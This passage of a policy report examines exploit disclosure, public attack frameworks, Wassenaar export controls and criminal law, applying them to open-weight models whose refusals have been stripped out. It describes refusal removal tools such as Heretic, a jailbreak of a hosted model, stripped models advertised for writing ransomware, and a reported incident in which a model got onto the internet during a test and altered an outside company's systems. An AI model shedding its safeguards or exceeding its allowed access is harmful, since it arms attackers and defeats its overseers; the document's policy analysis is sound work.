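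Neither argument held up. When the exploit came out before the patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 for other flaws, and detection signatures also arrived later. Computer Weekly reports that exploits came out before patches in about a third of cases.

The study's basic counts show how closely exploit code and attacks go together. Of all the flaws, 6.5% had public exploit code, attackers used 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. From these figures:

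- share attacked, with public code = 1.3 ÷ 6.5 = 20%
- share attacked, without public code = (3.7 − 1.3) ÷ (100 − 6.5) ≈ 2.6%

Flaws with public exploit code were about eight times as likely to be attacked as those without it. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much activity.

These are correlations, and publication probably didn't cause all of the difference. Researchers tend to write exploits for serious flaws in popular software, which criminals also tend to attack. Sometimes a researcher publishes because attacks have already begun. Patching may also have been slower because the flaws were harder to fix. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that the team ruled out several competing explanations, but nobody randomly assigned exploits to early or late release.

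The size of the effect also seems to depend on the sample and the measure. Kenna and Cyentia had earlier analysed 473 exploited flaws (TMCnet, 2020), and Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* put the attackers' average advantage in that work at 47 days. Both analyses still found an advantage for attackers. Kenna's business was helping companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefited from the idea that exploit code is an important warning sign.

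The 2021 study is weaker evidence against deadlines than against publishing exploits early, because it measured how fast organisations fixed their machines, and deadlines are mainly meant to make vendors write patches. The value of waiting to publish after a patch is released also varies by product. Organisations fixed half of their Google and Microsoft flaws in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP, a maker of business software. A 30-day delay would protect many users of Google and Microsoft products but hardly any users of Linux and SAP.

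Withholding exploits probably delays attackers less now than it did in those years. About two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public exploit code even then, and the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed that an attacker can now have a model write the exploit from the patch.

### The quarrel over free tools

A tool like Metasploit or Sliver raises a harder question than a single exploit, because no patch will make the whole tool obsolete. Paul Litvak, then a researcher at the security company Intezer, reported in *VB2020* (2020) that critics object that free tools arm attackers and that defenders lose a chance to "exact development costs" from them. Reliable attack software is expensive to write and maintain. A criminal gang that must pay programmers to build its own has less money for attacks, and some gangs would never manage to build any.

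People who publish tools reply that defenders can't prepare for a technique they have never seen. A free tool lets a small hospital run the same test as a bank, and students can learn from it without an employer to buy them a licence. Hilt and Zahravi recommend in *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* that defenders read red teams' public code to learn about new techniques and get better at detecting them before attackers use them.

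Litvak thought both camps were arguing from conviction, with very little data. He built a program that compiled public attack libraries into the many forms their code can take, then searched Intezer's malware database for the same patterns. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) describes 80 projects he checked this way and 29 more he added from security companies' reports. *malware gangs love open source* (2020), a repost of a ZDNet article, gives a total of 129 tools.

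He found that attackers at every level of skill used public tools, from ransomware gangs to government agencies. The most popular were libraries for hiding code in a computer's memory and programs for controlling a machine remotely. The least skilled groups pasted in code they didn't understand and left telltale text behind. More capable criminals adapted the tools to their needs, while the most skilled users added them to their own toolsets or used frameworks sparingly.

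Besides saving money, public attack tools could help attackers hide their identity. For two years, the hacking group Turla had used Metasploit as its first step into a network. If the attempt failed, Turla could withdraw and leave only traces of a tool that anybody might have used. A custom program would have given investigators much more evidence.

Litvak's map shows that attackers use free tools, but not how many attacks would have failed without them. A government agency, for example, could presumably write its own. Litvak told The Daily Swig that he lacked hard data on the benefits, and that he especially doubted the value of publishing full control frameworks, because they supply nearly everything an intruder needs. His own work also found that publication can help defenders. Because attackers reuse the published code, a rule that recognises that code can also detect their malware, and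 in June 2020 Intezer found tools belonging to the Lazarus group that almost no security product had detected. He urged developers to put unusual values in their tools to make this easier.

Later work has mostly documented more misuse. Hilt and Zahravi list 15 open-source tools that state-linked groups have used, and argue that free tools help poorer states begin hacking. Recorded Future found that most of the twenty leading offensive tools in 2025 were fully or partly open source. Neither measured how many attacks the same tools had helped defenders prevent, so that half of the evidence Litvak wanted is still missing.

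### Testing the comparison

When a researcher discloses a flaw in a hospital's server software, the vendor can fix it, and exploits for that flaw stop working on every machine that gets the fix. When somebody publishes a stripped GLM-5.3, however, Z.ai can change its next model but can't repair the copies already in circulation. A 90-day disclosure deadline would therefore achieve nothing, because no one could use that time to make the published model safe. Coordinated disclosure still suits the flaws that a tester finds with a stripped model, since she can report them to the vendor as usual.

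A model is also far more general than a framework. Each exploit in Metasploit attacks a particular flaw and becomes less useful as people patch that flaw. A model can try to write an exploit for a flaw found next month, and the same model may help with a fraud or a bomb. But somebody has usually tested a framework's exploits, while GLM-5.3 usually failed to complete an exploit on ExploitBench. The two also work well together, and attackers combined them in some of the cases behind the NCSC's November warning. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods, now includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder used public tools.

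If a model operates Sliver, existing detection rules for Sliver may still catch the attack. Google could write rules for Cobalt Strike because its Beacon has to run on the victim's machine, where security software can find it. Nobody can write such rules for the model, since it never needs to run there and the code it writes may look different each time. A publisher could follow Litvak's advice and train a stripped model to leave an odd mark in its code, but anyone with the weights could probably train the mark out.

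Takedowns have the same limit. Police could find cracked copies of Cobalt Strike because its Beacons must be able to reach a control server over the internet. A stripped model on a laptop needs no server, so takedowns could reach only hosted services. Copyright would also help officials less, because Fortra never allowed anyone to crack its product, whereas developers of open-weight models often permit modification.

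Warning the developer works better, at least if it happens early enough. A researcher who finds a new way to remove refusals could tell the companies that are about to publish models and give them a few months to strengthen their training. She could also publish her finding without a program that automates it, much like describing a software flaw but withholding the exploit. Arditi and colleagues' paper described the weakness, and Heretic later automated its use, which makes Heretic closer to a Metasploit exploit than any single stripped model is.

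Delaying a release is most useful when the original developer does it. Z.ai's two-week wait gave vetted partners a head start that no one else could cut short. If a red team waits a month before posting its stripped copy of a published model, someone else can post one on the first day. The red team's delay would matter only if the model were so large or so hard to strip that few others could do it.

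Screening users also makes sense for stripped models, but Cobalt Strike's history supports it much more for hosted access than for downloads. Fortra's checks were fairly thorough, but they stopped mattering once a single copy leaked. Customers of a hosted model never receive a copy. The host should still be careful about whom it turns away. Companies that build defences against stripped models need to study them, so admitting only red teams would repeat the mistake Trellix complained about.

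Some people will still need the weights, such as a subcontractor who has to work offline inside the hospital. The owner could give each recipient a slightly different version of the model, an idea borrowed from Fortra's customer number. If a version appeared on Hugging Face, the owner would know whose copy had leaked. This would work best against carelessness, because a recipient who meant to leak the model could retrain it first to remove the mark, or compare two versions to find it. The owner would also learn of a leak only after strangers had the file.

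## The fight over export controls on intrusion software

Fortra screens Cobalt Strike's buyers mostly by choice. An export control makes screening compulsory by requiring a company to get a licence from its government before it sends a listed product abroad. The government may approve every sale, so a control isn't a ban. In 2013, 41 states agreed to require licences for tools that create and control what they called intrusion software. They argued for years about how to define those tools, and anyone who drafts a rule on stripped models will face many of the same difficulties.

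The 41 states belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) traces it to the mid-1990s, when it replaced the Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. Its members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member then writes the lists into its own law and decides which licences to grant. No member can veto another's sale. Russia is a member, but China, where developers make most of the leading open-weight models, is not.

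### Why Britain and France wanted controls

During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western commercial software to spy on dissidents. Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that human rights organisations sued a French company for supplying the Libyan government with equipment that activists said had enabled torture. In Britain, Privacy International and other groups pressed the government to restrict sales of software that could intercept email, instant messages and webcam images. Britain and France then negotiated two additions to the Wassenaar list, one for intrusion software and one for systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale.

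There is a good human-rights case for licensing. A dissident can't ask the local police for protection if the police bought the spyware, and the seller may have broken no law at home. A licence requirement makes officials in the seller's country consider the buyer before the sale. Licensing also suits this trade better than it suits cybercrime, because a company that sells to governments has an address, a sales team and a product to support.

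Privacy International wanted effective controls but worried that they would also affect security research. It reports in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that officials involved in the drafting told it they had never intended this.

### The definition and the two steps

The definition appears in full in the American proposal to adopt it, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. To count as intrusion software, a program must meet three conditions:

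1. Somebody specially designed or modified it to do what the second condition describes.
2. It avoids detection by a device's monitoring tools, or defeats the device's "protective countermeasures".
3. It extracts data, changes system or user data, or changes a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside.

Monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques designed to make code run safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to part of the machine, and address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where code sits in memory so that an attacker can't predict its location. The definition of intrusion software excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking a company's equipment.

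If the hospital's tester writes an exploit that gets past the randomisation on the appointments server and makes the server run her commands, the exploit meets all three conditions. A program that deletes the hospital's files changes data, but it isn't intrusion software if it neither hides itself nor defeats a protection.

The tester still wouldn't need a licence to send her exploit abroad, because the list doesn't control intrusion software itself. It controls equipment and software specially designed or modified for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it. It also controls "technology", roughly technical know-how, for developing intrusion software. A seller of commercial spyware needs a licence for the console that police use to send and direct the spyware, but not for the program on the dissident's phone. Privacy International explains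 that the drafters chose this structure because a control on malware would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples.

### The American proposal of 2015

The European Union's version took effect at the end of 2014. The United States doesn't adopt Wassenaar changes automatically, and in May 2015 BIS published a proposal for comment. It would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with almost no exemptions. BIS promised to look favourably on some exports, including those to most American subsidiaries and to the governments of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It would have judged the rest case by case, taking human rights into account. Applicants would have had to hand over relevant source code if BIS asked for it.

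The harshest provision was a "policy of presumptive denial" for products that had or supported rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw the vendor has not yet fixed. Spyware companies want zero-day exploits, but researchers also create them when they prove that a newly found flaw is dangerous.

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, objected that the proposal would affect his laboratory. Many of his graduate students were foreign, and American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Published research was exempt, but Bratus often worked under confidentiality agreements that prevented publication. BIS had assured researchers that information about a flaw's causes would remain uncontrolled. Bratus (2015) replied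 that a detailed account of an unknown flaw's causes was exactly the knowledge that lets someone exploit it.

He also listed defensive products that the wording seemed to cover. Security companies run captured malware inside isolated test systems to see what it does, and those systems are specially designed to communicate with intrusion software. Training courses give students deliberately vulnerable programs to attack.

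A year earlier, Bratus, Locasto and Shubina had criticised both steps of the definition in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (2014). They thought the first step covered ordinary engineering. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, rewrites a running program's instructions in memory so that other code runs instead. Programmers use this technique to debug software and repair it without shutting it down, but malware authors also use it to insert their own code. The exclusion for debuggers might not help, because it covers finished products, and a court might not recognise the component that interrupts a program as a debugger if it had no graphical interface.

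Bratus and colleagues' objection to the second step bears more directly on AI because it concerns programs that write exploits, as a model can. Some research programs search software for bugs and write an exploit for each one they can, which shows developers which bugs to fix first. The exploits would not be controlled, but the program that wrote them would need a licence because it was designed for "generation". Bratus and colleagues argued that software engineering advances by automating manual work, so a control on automation would hold back defenders most.

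They went too far when they wrote that in the long run all innovative software is intrusion software. Most new software defeats no protection, and the words "specially designed" exclude much of the rest. But they were right that the definition described techniques that honest and dishonest programmers both use.

*Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security*, a 2015 blog post by addxorrol, a researcher in Switzerland, warns that export controls could give governments power over researchers. In its scenario, an intelligence service tells a young researcher that he has been breaking export law by reporting browser flaws to an American company. It offers to permit his future exports if he first lets it use his exploits for three months. A control meant to restrain surveillance would thus help a government get the tools for it. The post assumes that exploits themselves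 need a licence, which American officials denied. However, the know-how that researchers exchange along with an exploit could still need one, so the worry was partly justified.

*Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019) cites, among the complaints of overbroad wording, a comment joined by Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. So the opposition wasn't only companies protecting their sales. BIS received almost 300 comments and answered with 32 frequently asked questions, which provoked more objections. In March 2016 Penny Pritzker, the commerce secretary, told industry groups that the United States would not adopt the controls and would ask the other members to delete them. That December the other members refused to accept even narrower wording.

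### The changes of December 2017

American negotiators had more success a year later, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement narrowed the wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". This probably exempts defenders' test systems, which exchange data with malware but don't direct it against anyone. "Generation" and "delivery" stayed on the list, so the change did not loosen the controls on programs that write exploits.

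The members also exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. As defined, both require the recipient to be responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair, and the exchange to serve that repair. The hospital's tester can therefore explain her exploit to the vendor of the appointments software, wherever the vendor is. The exemption doesn't cover two researchers who privately exchange techniques out of general curiosity. In a further note, the members excluded tools that only install updates with the owner's permission.

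Katie Moussouris, who tested Fable 5's refusals years later, had advised the American delegation and welcomed the result. Hinck was less sure, because the broad definition of intrusion software hadn't changed and the new exemptions didn't clearly protect legitimate tools used for purposes they didn't cover.

### The American rule of 2021

The United States finally adopted the controls in BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. The rule comes with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which permits most exports without an application. The main limits depend on who receives the tool:

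| Recipient | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the strictest American embargoes | No |
| A government body in a country on any of several lists of concern | Generally no, even to help repair a flaw |
| A private body in a country on the two strictest of those lists, which include China and Russia | Only for disclosure or incident response, or if it is a bank, an insurer, a medical institution or an American subsidiary |
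| Most other recipients | Yes |

Whoever the recipient is, an exporter can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's authorisation. The owner's written permission also distinguishes red teaming from criminal intrusion, so export law already has a working test for authorised use.

BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains how the rule affects testers who work abroad. Suppose the hospital's tester is American and the hospital is overseas. If she runs her attack software from a server in the United States, she exports nothing. If she takes it abroad on her laptop and brings it home, a separate exception for tools of the trade usually covers her. Installing it on the hospital's network may be an export, but ACE would cover a private hospital, even in China. A state-run hospital there is harder to classify because it might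 count as both a medical institution and a government body.

Small details can determine whether a licence is needed. In one of the bureau's examples, an American professional trains a partner company's security staff in a country of concern. She can share the controlled tools with them under ACE, but she needs a licence once the partner invites a few local officials to watch.

BIS estimated that the rule would produce 170 extra licence applications a year and $2,520 in paperwork. The paperwork figure is based on about half an hour per form at $30 an hour. It excludes the time lawyers spend working out whether a form is necessary, which probably costs more. One commenter called the estimate far too low, but nobody supplied a better one.

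The interim rule drew only 12 comments. One company complained that the limits on people acting for governments would discourage work with foreign researchers, because exporters would have to check each person's government ties before talking to them. In the final rule (Federal Register, 2022), BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but it kept the limits because a government could otherwise get the tools through someone acting on its behalf. Many penetration-testing products use encryption and so fall under older encryption rules, which have their own exception. Because a seller might have avoided the ban on unauthorised use by adding encryption, BIS added the same ban to that exception.

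### Effects on spyware and research

There is little evidence that the controls reduced spyware sales. Hinck reports that revelations of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the EU adopted the controls. Sales might have been higher without them, and governments may have licensed some of the sales that came to light. Still, the revelations show that listing a product doesn't stop its sale if the licensing authority is willing to approve it.

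The EU responded with a revised law on dual-use exports, Regulation 2021/821, which kept the Wassenaar list and added controls on unlisted cyber-surveillance products based on their intended use. An exporter needs permission if its government has warned that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must report it. These controls can cover some products that a list would miss, but they rely on exporters to investigate their customers honestly.

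VUPEN, which sold zero-day exploits to governments, announced a new policy of supplying only approved agencies in approved countries, according to Just Security's *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More*. VUPEN thought the new controls covered its exploits, but according to later American guidance they don't. The controls may therefore have deterred some sales through a misunderstanding, though the announcement doesn't show whether sales fell.

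The predicted damage to research is just as hard to confirm. The 2015 proposal never took effect, so its critics' forecasts went untested in the United States. European researchers worked under the original 2013 wording for nearly four years, but nobody seems to have compared how many flaws they reported to foreign vendors before and after the change.

### Putting models through the definition

Suppose an American security firm wants to send three unpublished products to a client abroad. The first is a general model, such as GLM-5.3, with its refusals stripped out. The second is the same stripped model after further training on writing exploits. The third is an attack agent, which is either model combined with software that lets it scan networks, send exploits and direct the machines it compromises. The answers below are an interpretation of the text, since BIS hasn't ruled on such products.

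| Test | Stripped general model | Stripped model tuned for exploits | Attack agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed or modified to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections | No | No | Only if part of it runs on the target and does this |
| Extracts or changes data, or diverts a program | No, though its output may | No, though its output may | Yes, if that part does so |
| Designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | Probably not | Probably yes | Yes |
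| Likely result | No licence under these entries | Controlled | Controlled |

The stripped general model doesn't fit the definition, even though somebody has modified it to defeat a protection. The definition means protections that keep code on a device running safely, and refusals don't do that. BIS says a commercial tool for jailbreaking phones can need a licence, since it delivers exploits that break the phone's own security. Heretic doesn't break the security of the computer that runs the model, so it fails the same part of the definition as the stripped model.

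An exploit that the model writes may well be intrusion software. The second step is whether the model was "specially designed or modified" to generate it, and a general model probably doesn't meet that test. It can write ordinary letters as well as exploits, and the firm modified it to answer every kind of request. A regulator could argue that a firm shows the model's purpose by advertising it for offensive work, but that argument would rest on the advertisement, which the firm could rewrite.

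The result changes if the firm trains the model further on exploits, because it has then modified the model to generate intrusion software, much like the exploit-writing programs that worried Bratus and colleagues. A good motive doesn't take the model off the control list, because the Wassenaar exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers technology and not software. The firm would have to rely on ACE.

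Whether a model refuses requests makes no difference at any stage of applying the export controls. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber extra training in exploit development, so its weights would probably need an export licence too, even though it still declines some requests. The controls treat the stock GLM-5.3 the same as the stripped copy. A definition written for attack tools therefore can't serve as a rule on removing a model's safeguards.

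The agent most clearly meets the test for control, because its purpose is to deliver exploits and operate the machines they compromise. If the firm built it on the general model, the surrounding software would need a licence, but the model alone might not. The client could download a stripped model separately and attach it. An ordinary coding assistant would also fall outside the controls, even if an attacker told it to break into a hospital, because nobody designed it for that.

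The controls have a gap for agents that install themselves on the victim's machine. BIS does not control intrusion software itself under these entries, and it classes any program that meets the definition as intrusion software, even if the program also controls or delivers other intrusion software. An agent that hid on a hospital's server and attacked other machines from there might need no licence, although the console directing it from outside would. Separate rules on military weapons might apply to the worst cases.

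All of this assumes that a model is software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that weights are probably technology instead. On that reading, the tuned model might fall under the entry for technology to develop intrusion software, though the general model probably still wouldn't. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an entry for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers kept them private, but the bureau rescinded the framework in May of that year.

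A model's outputs can raise a separate problem because, as a Just Security article points out, a foreign user may get controlled information from a model without obtaining its weights. If a hosted stripped model gives a foreign customer a finished exploit, these controls don't cover the exploit. If the model also explains how to make such exploits reliable, that explanation might be controlled technology, unless it is already public or helps somebody repair the flaw. It would be very hard for a host to tell the two apart in an ordinary conversation.

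Access to a hosted model is probably not an export, because the customer never receives the model. The Commerce Department took the opposite view in its June 2026 order against Anthropic, an approach that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel.

### Published weights

If the firm published the tuned model or the agent, neither would need a licence. American export rules don't apply to published software or technology, which broadly means anything the public can get and pass on without restriction. The Wassenaar list has a similar exemption for the public domain. The exemption is why Metasploit's free version needs no licence, and it protects researchers who publish their findings.

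The publication exemption makes the riskier way of sharing a model legally easier. Suppose the firm has tuned a stripped model for exploits and wants to lend it to one private security company in China. It needs a licence unless the loan is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. If it posts the weights on Hugging Face instead, it needs no licence, and that company, the Chinese government and any criminal can download them. A download page that admitted only vetted testers might not count as publication, so a publisher that restricted access could face more legal trouble than one that let anyone download the weights.

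Closing this gap would be difficult. The Harvard essay links the exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. A control on published weights would also affect researchers who use open models to study safety. A new Wassenaar entry would need the consent of every member, including Russia, and wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai.

### Defining a tool by function, purpose or user

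The first step of the Wassenaar definition mostly describes what software does, such as getting past a protection or diverting a program. Officials can test this without guessing at anyone's motives. But legitimate software does the same things, as Detours shows. A rule on every model that can write a working exploit would be too broad in the same way. It would cover stock GLM-5.3 and the best general models from American companies, and more models each year.

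The phrase "specially designed" narrows the control by making it depend on the maker's intent. This excludes general tools, and Privacy International thought it would protect most research. But few countries define the phrase, and a seller can describe the same product as a weapon or a training aid. The test also works badly for AI, because general training can produce a dangerous ability that nobody designed. In tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits even though nobody had tuned it for attack. A rule based on purpose would miss such a model while covering a much weaker one labelled as a hacking tool.

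ACE depends mainly on who will receive the tool and whether the target's owner has agreed, because the hospital's tester and a thief may want identical software. One objection is that somebody has to check these things. A large company can look into a foreign researcher's government ties, but a volunteer may decide that the conversation isn't worth the risk. Another objection is that some of the governments that write the lists of trusted users buy spyware themselves.

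This approach also works only if the sender knows who the recipient is. A legal duty to check customers would change little for OpenAI, which already vets Daybreak applicants, but would change much more for Abliteration.ai. Someone who posts a stripped model for anyone to download can't know who will receive it, and could comply only by not posting it.

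## What current law and platform rules can reach

In June 2026 the US government used export law to take two hosted models off the market within a day. It could do this because one American company ran both models on servers it controlled. Nobody controls every copy of a published safety-stripped model, so the law has to apply to the people who make, sell, host or use it.

### The export order of 12 June

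On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This kind of letter, known as an "is informed" letter, lets BIS, the bureau that runs American export controls, impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials had regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never issued one this broad.

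The order covered anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The order as written already covered cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

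The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's guardrails and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or pull the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about.

The order's legal basis was shaky. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on it, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. Commerce also cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology. Neither establishes that using a hosted model is an export, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made much the same argument. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives had thought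 it necessary to pass a bill extending export law to remote access.

Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that on 26 June Commerce allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and that this included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and the models became available again on 1 July.

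Z.ai had meanwhile released GLM-5.2. Sources differ on the date, but CAISI gives 16 June, four days after the order. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes Silicon Valley praising the new model while officials debated what to do about Anthropic's. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models at hacking, but an order like the one to Anthropic would have achieved nothing against it, because Z.ai is a Chinese company and American export rules don't cover published software. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face to run its tests.

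BIS could send a similar letter to an American company, such as Abliteration.ai, that hosts a stripped model, though the letter would rest on the same disputed theory. BIS couldn't use such a letter to recall a stripped model that someone had already published.

The publication exemption has exceptions. Since 2020, American export rules have covered files posted online that are ready to feed into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun. A similar exception for model weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a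 narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### A voluntary framework that exempts open models

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new frontier models. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A Just Security essay argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and the order invoked none.

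The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June letter made the framework compulsory in practice. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. OpenAI had not received an export order, but it had just seen a competitor receive one.

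The framework apparently doesn't cover stripped models. Wright reports that it exempts all open-source models, and MacCarthy (2026) describes the same exclusion in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Outsiders can't check the wording because the administration has kept the framework secret. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October Conner (2026) still listed which models it covers as an open question in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

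If the reports are right, the exemption oddly spares open models a review that closed ones might face. MacCarthy uses Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would therefore escape review. The government can pressure a company to withdraw a closed model after release, but a review of an open model has to come before release.

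### Offences that cover hacking tools

Criminal law already restricts hacking tools, and it applies to individuals as well as companies. The main international model is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. The United States, Britain and Germany are parties, but China and Russia are not.

Article 6 requires each country to criminalise making, selling, distributing or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences such as illegal access or damaging data. The person must also intend someone to use it for such an offence. The article doesn't impose liability for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system. Countries can opt out of parts of the article.

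The drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove exclusive design. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal might use. They settled on tools designed "primarily" for crime and expected that word to exclude most dual-use tools.

| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Authorised testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Making, selling, distributing or possessing a program designed or adapted primarily for hacking offences | Intent that someone will use it for an offence | Expressly excluded |
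| Britain's Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making, adapting, supplying or obtaining any "article", including data | Intent, or for suppliers, belief that an offence is likely | No express exemption, but access with permission isn't an offence |
| Germany's criminal code, section 202c | Making, obtaining, selling or distributing a program whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data | Intent to prepare such an offence | Outside the offence, on the constitutional court's reading |

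Under all three laws, the hospital's tester can keep a stripped model for a job the hospital has authorised. A thief who obtains the same model to break into the hospital commits an offence in Britain as soon as he gets it, although the police would need evidence of his plan.

Publishing a stripped model is harder to classify. The word "primarily" raises much the same difficulty as Wassenaar's "specially designed", and a court would probably not find that a general-purpose stripped model was adapted mainly for hacking. The publisher usually doesn't intend a crime either. A person who sells a stripped model on a criminal forum, with instructions for robbing companies, would have a much weaker defence.

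Britain's law is the strictest on suppliers because it doesn't always require intent. A person can commit an offence by supplying something they believe is likely to be used in a crime. Suppose a thousand people download a stripped model and ten of them use it to break into computers. The publisher may be almost certain that somebody will commit a crime with it, yet believe that any particular downloader is 99% likely to be harmless. The law doesn't specify which of these beliefs counts. Guidance directs prosecutors to consider whether a tool has wide legitimate use, is sold through legitimate channels, or was developed solely for crime. Those factors favour the publisher of a general stripped model, but they wouldn't protect someone who knowingly supplied one to a thief.

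In Germany, section 202c alarmed security professionals when it took effect in 2007, because its wording seemed to cover their ordinary tools. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaints as inadmissible in 2009, but read the section narrowly. Under that reading, somebody must have developed or modified the program for crime, not merely made one suitable for it. That purpose must also be visible from outside, for example in the program's design or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use.

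On this reading, a publisher's description of a model could decide the case. Stokel-Walker found a stripped GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). This description doesn't prove a criminal purpose, because red teams sometimes imitate ransomware to test a client's defences. It is still much better evidence of one than the word "abliterated", though a careful seller can delete it.

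American law is weaker against suppliers, which matters because Hugging Face and Abliteration.ai are both American companies. The main federal anti-hacking statute punishes trafficking in passwords but does not make it a general offence to supply attack software. Prosecutors can charge a supplier with conspiracy or with aiding a particular crime, but they must then prove that the supplier meant to help.

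### Britain's ban with a testing exemption

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 goes further. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that someone who possesses such a tool planned to produce any images.

Developers who test whether an ordinary image model would produce such material have to try to make it do so, and the resulting image may be illegal to create or possess. The government therefore added a power for ministers to authorise testers, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, to check models under set conditions.

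This is a useful example of how to ban a tool while still allowing people to test for the harm, but it is much easier to apply to abuse imagery than to hacking. Nobody has a legitimate use for the images themselves, and only a few specialist organisations need to test for them. Working exploits have many legitimate uses, and thousands of firms and individuals might need a model to write them. If ministers had to approve each tester in advance, they would be running something like OpenAI's Daybreak programme for the whole country, and independent testers might again be left out.

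The ban also depends on what the tool was made or adapted to do. A stripped text model has no specific purpose of that kind, so the ban normally wouldn't cover it. A similar ban on models "adapted for hacking" would have the same problem with general models as Article 6 does.

### European duties on people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with large cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who violate these duties and order them to restrict or recall a model.

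Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider, with duties of their own. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the suggested threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

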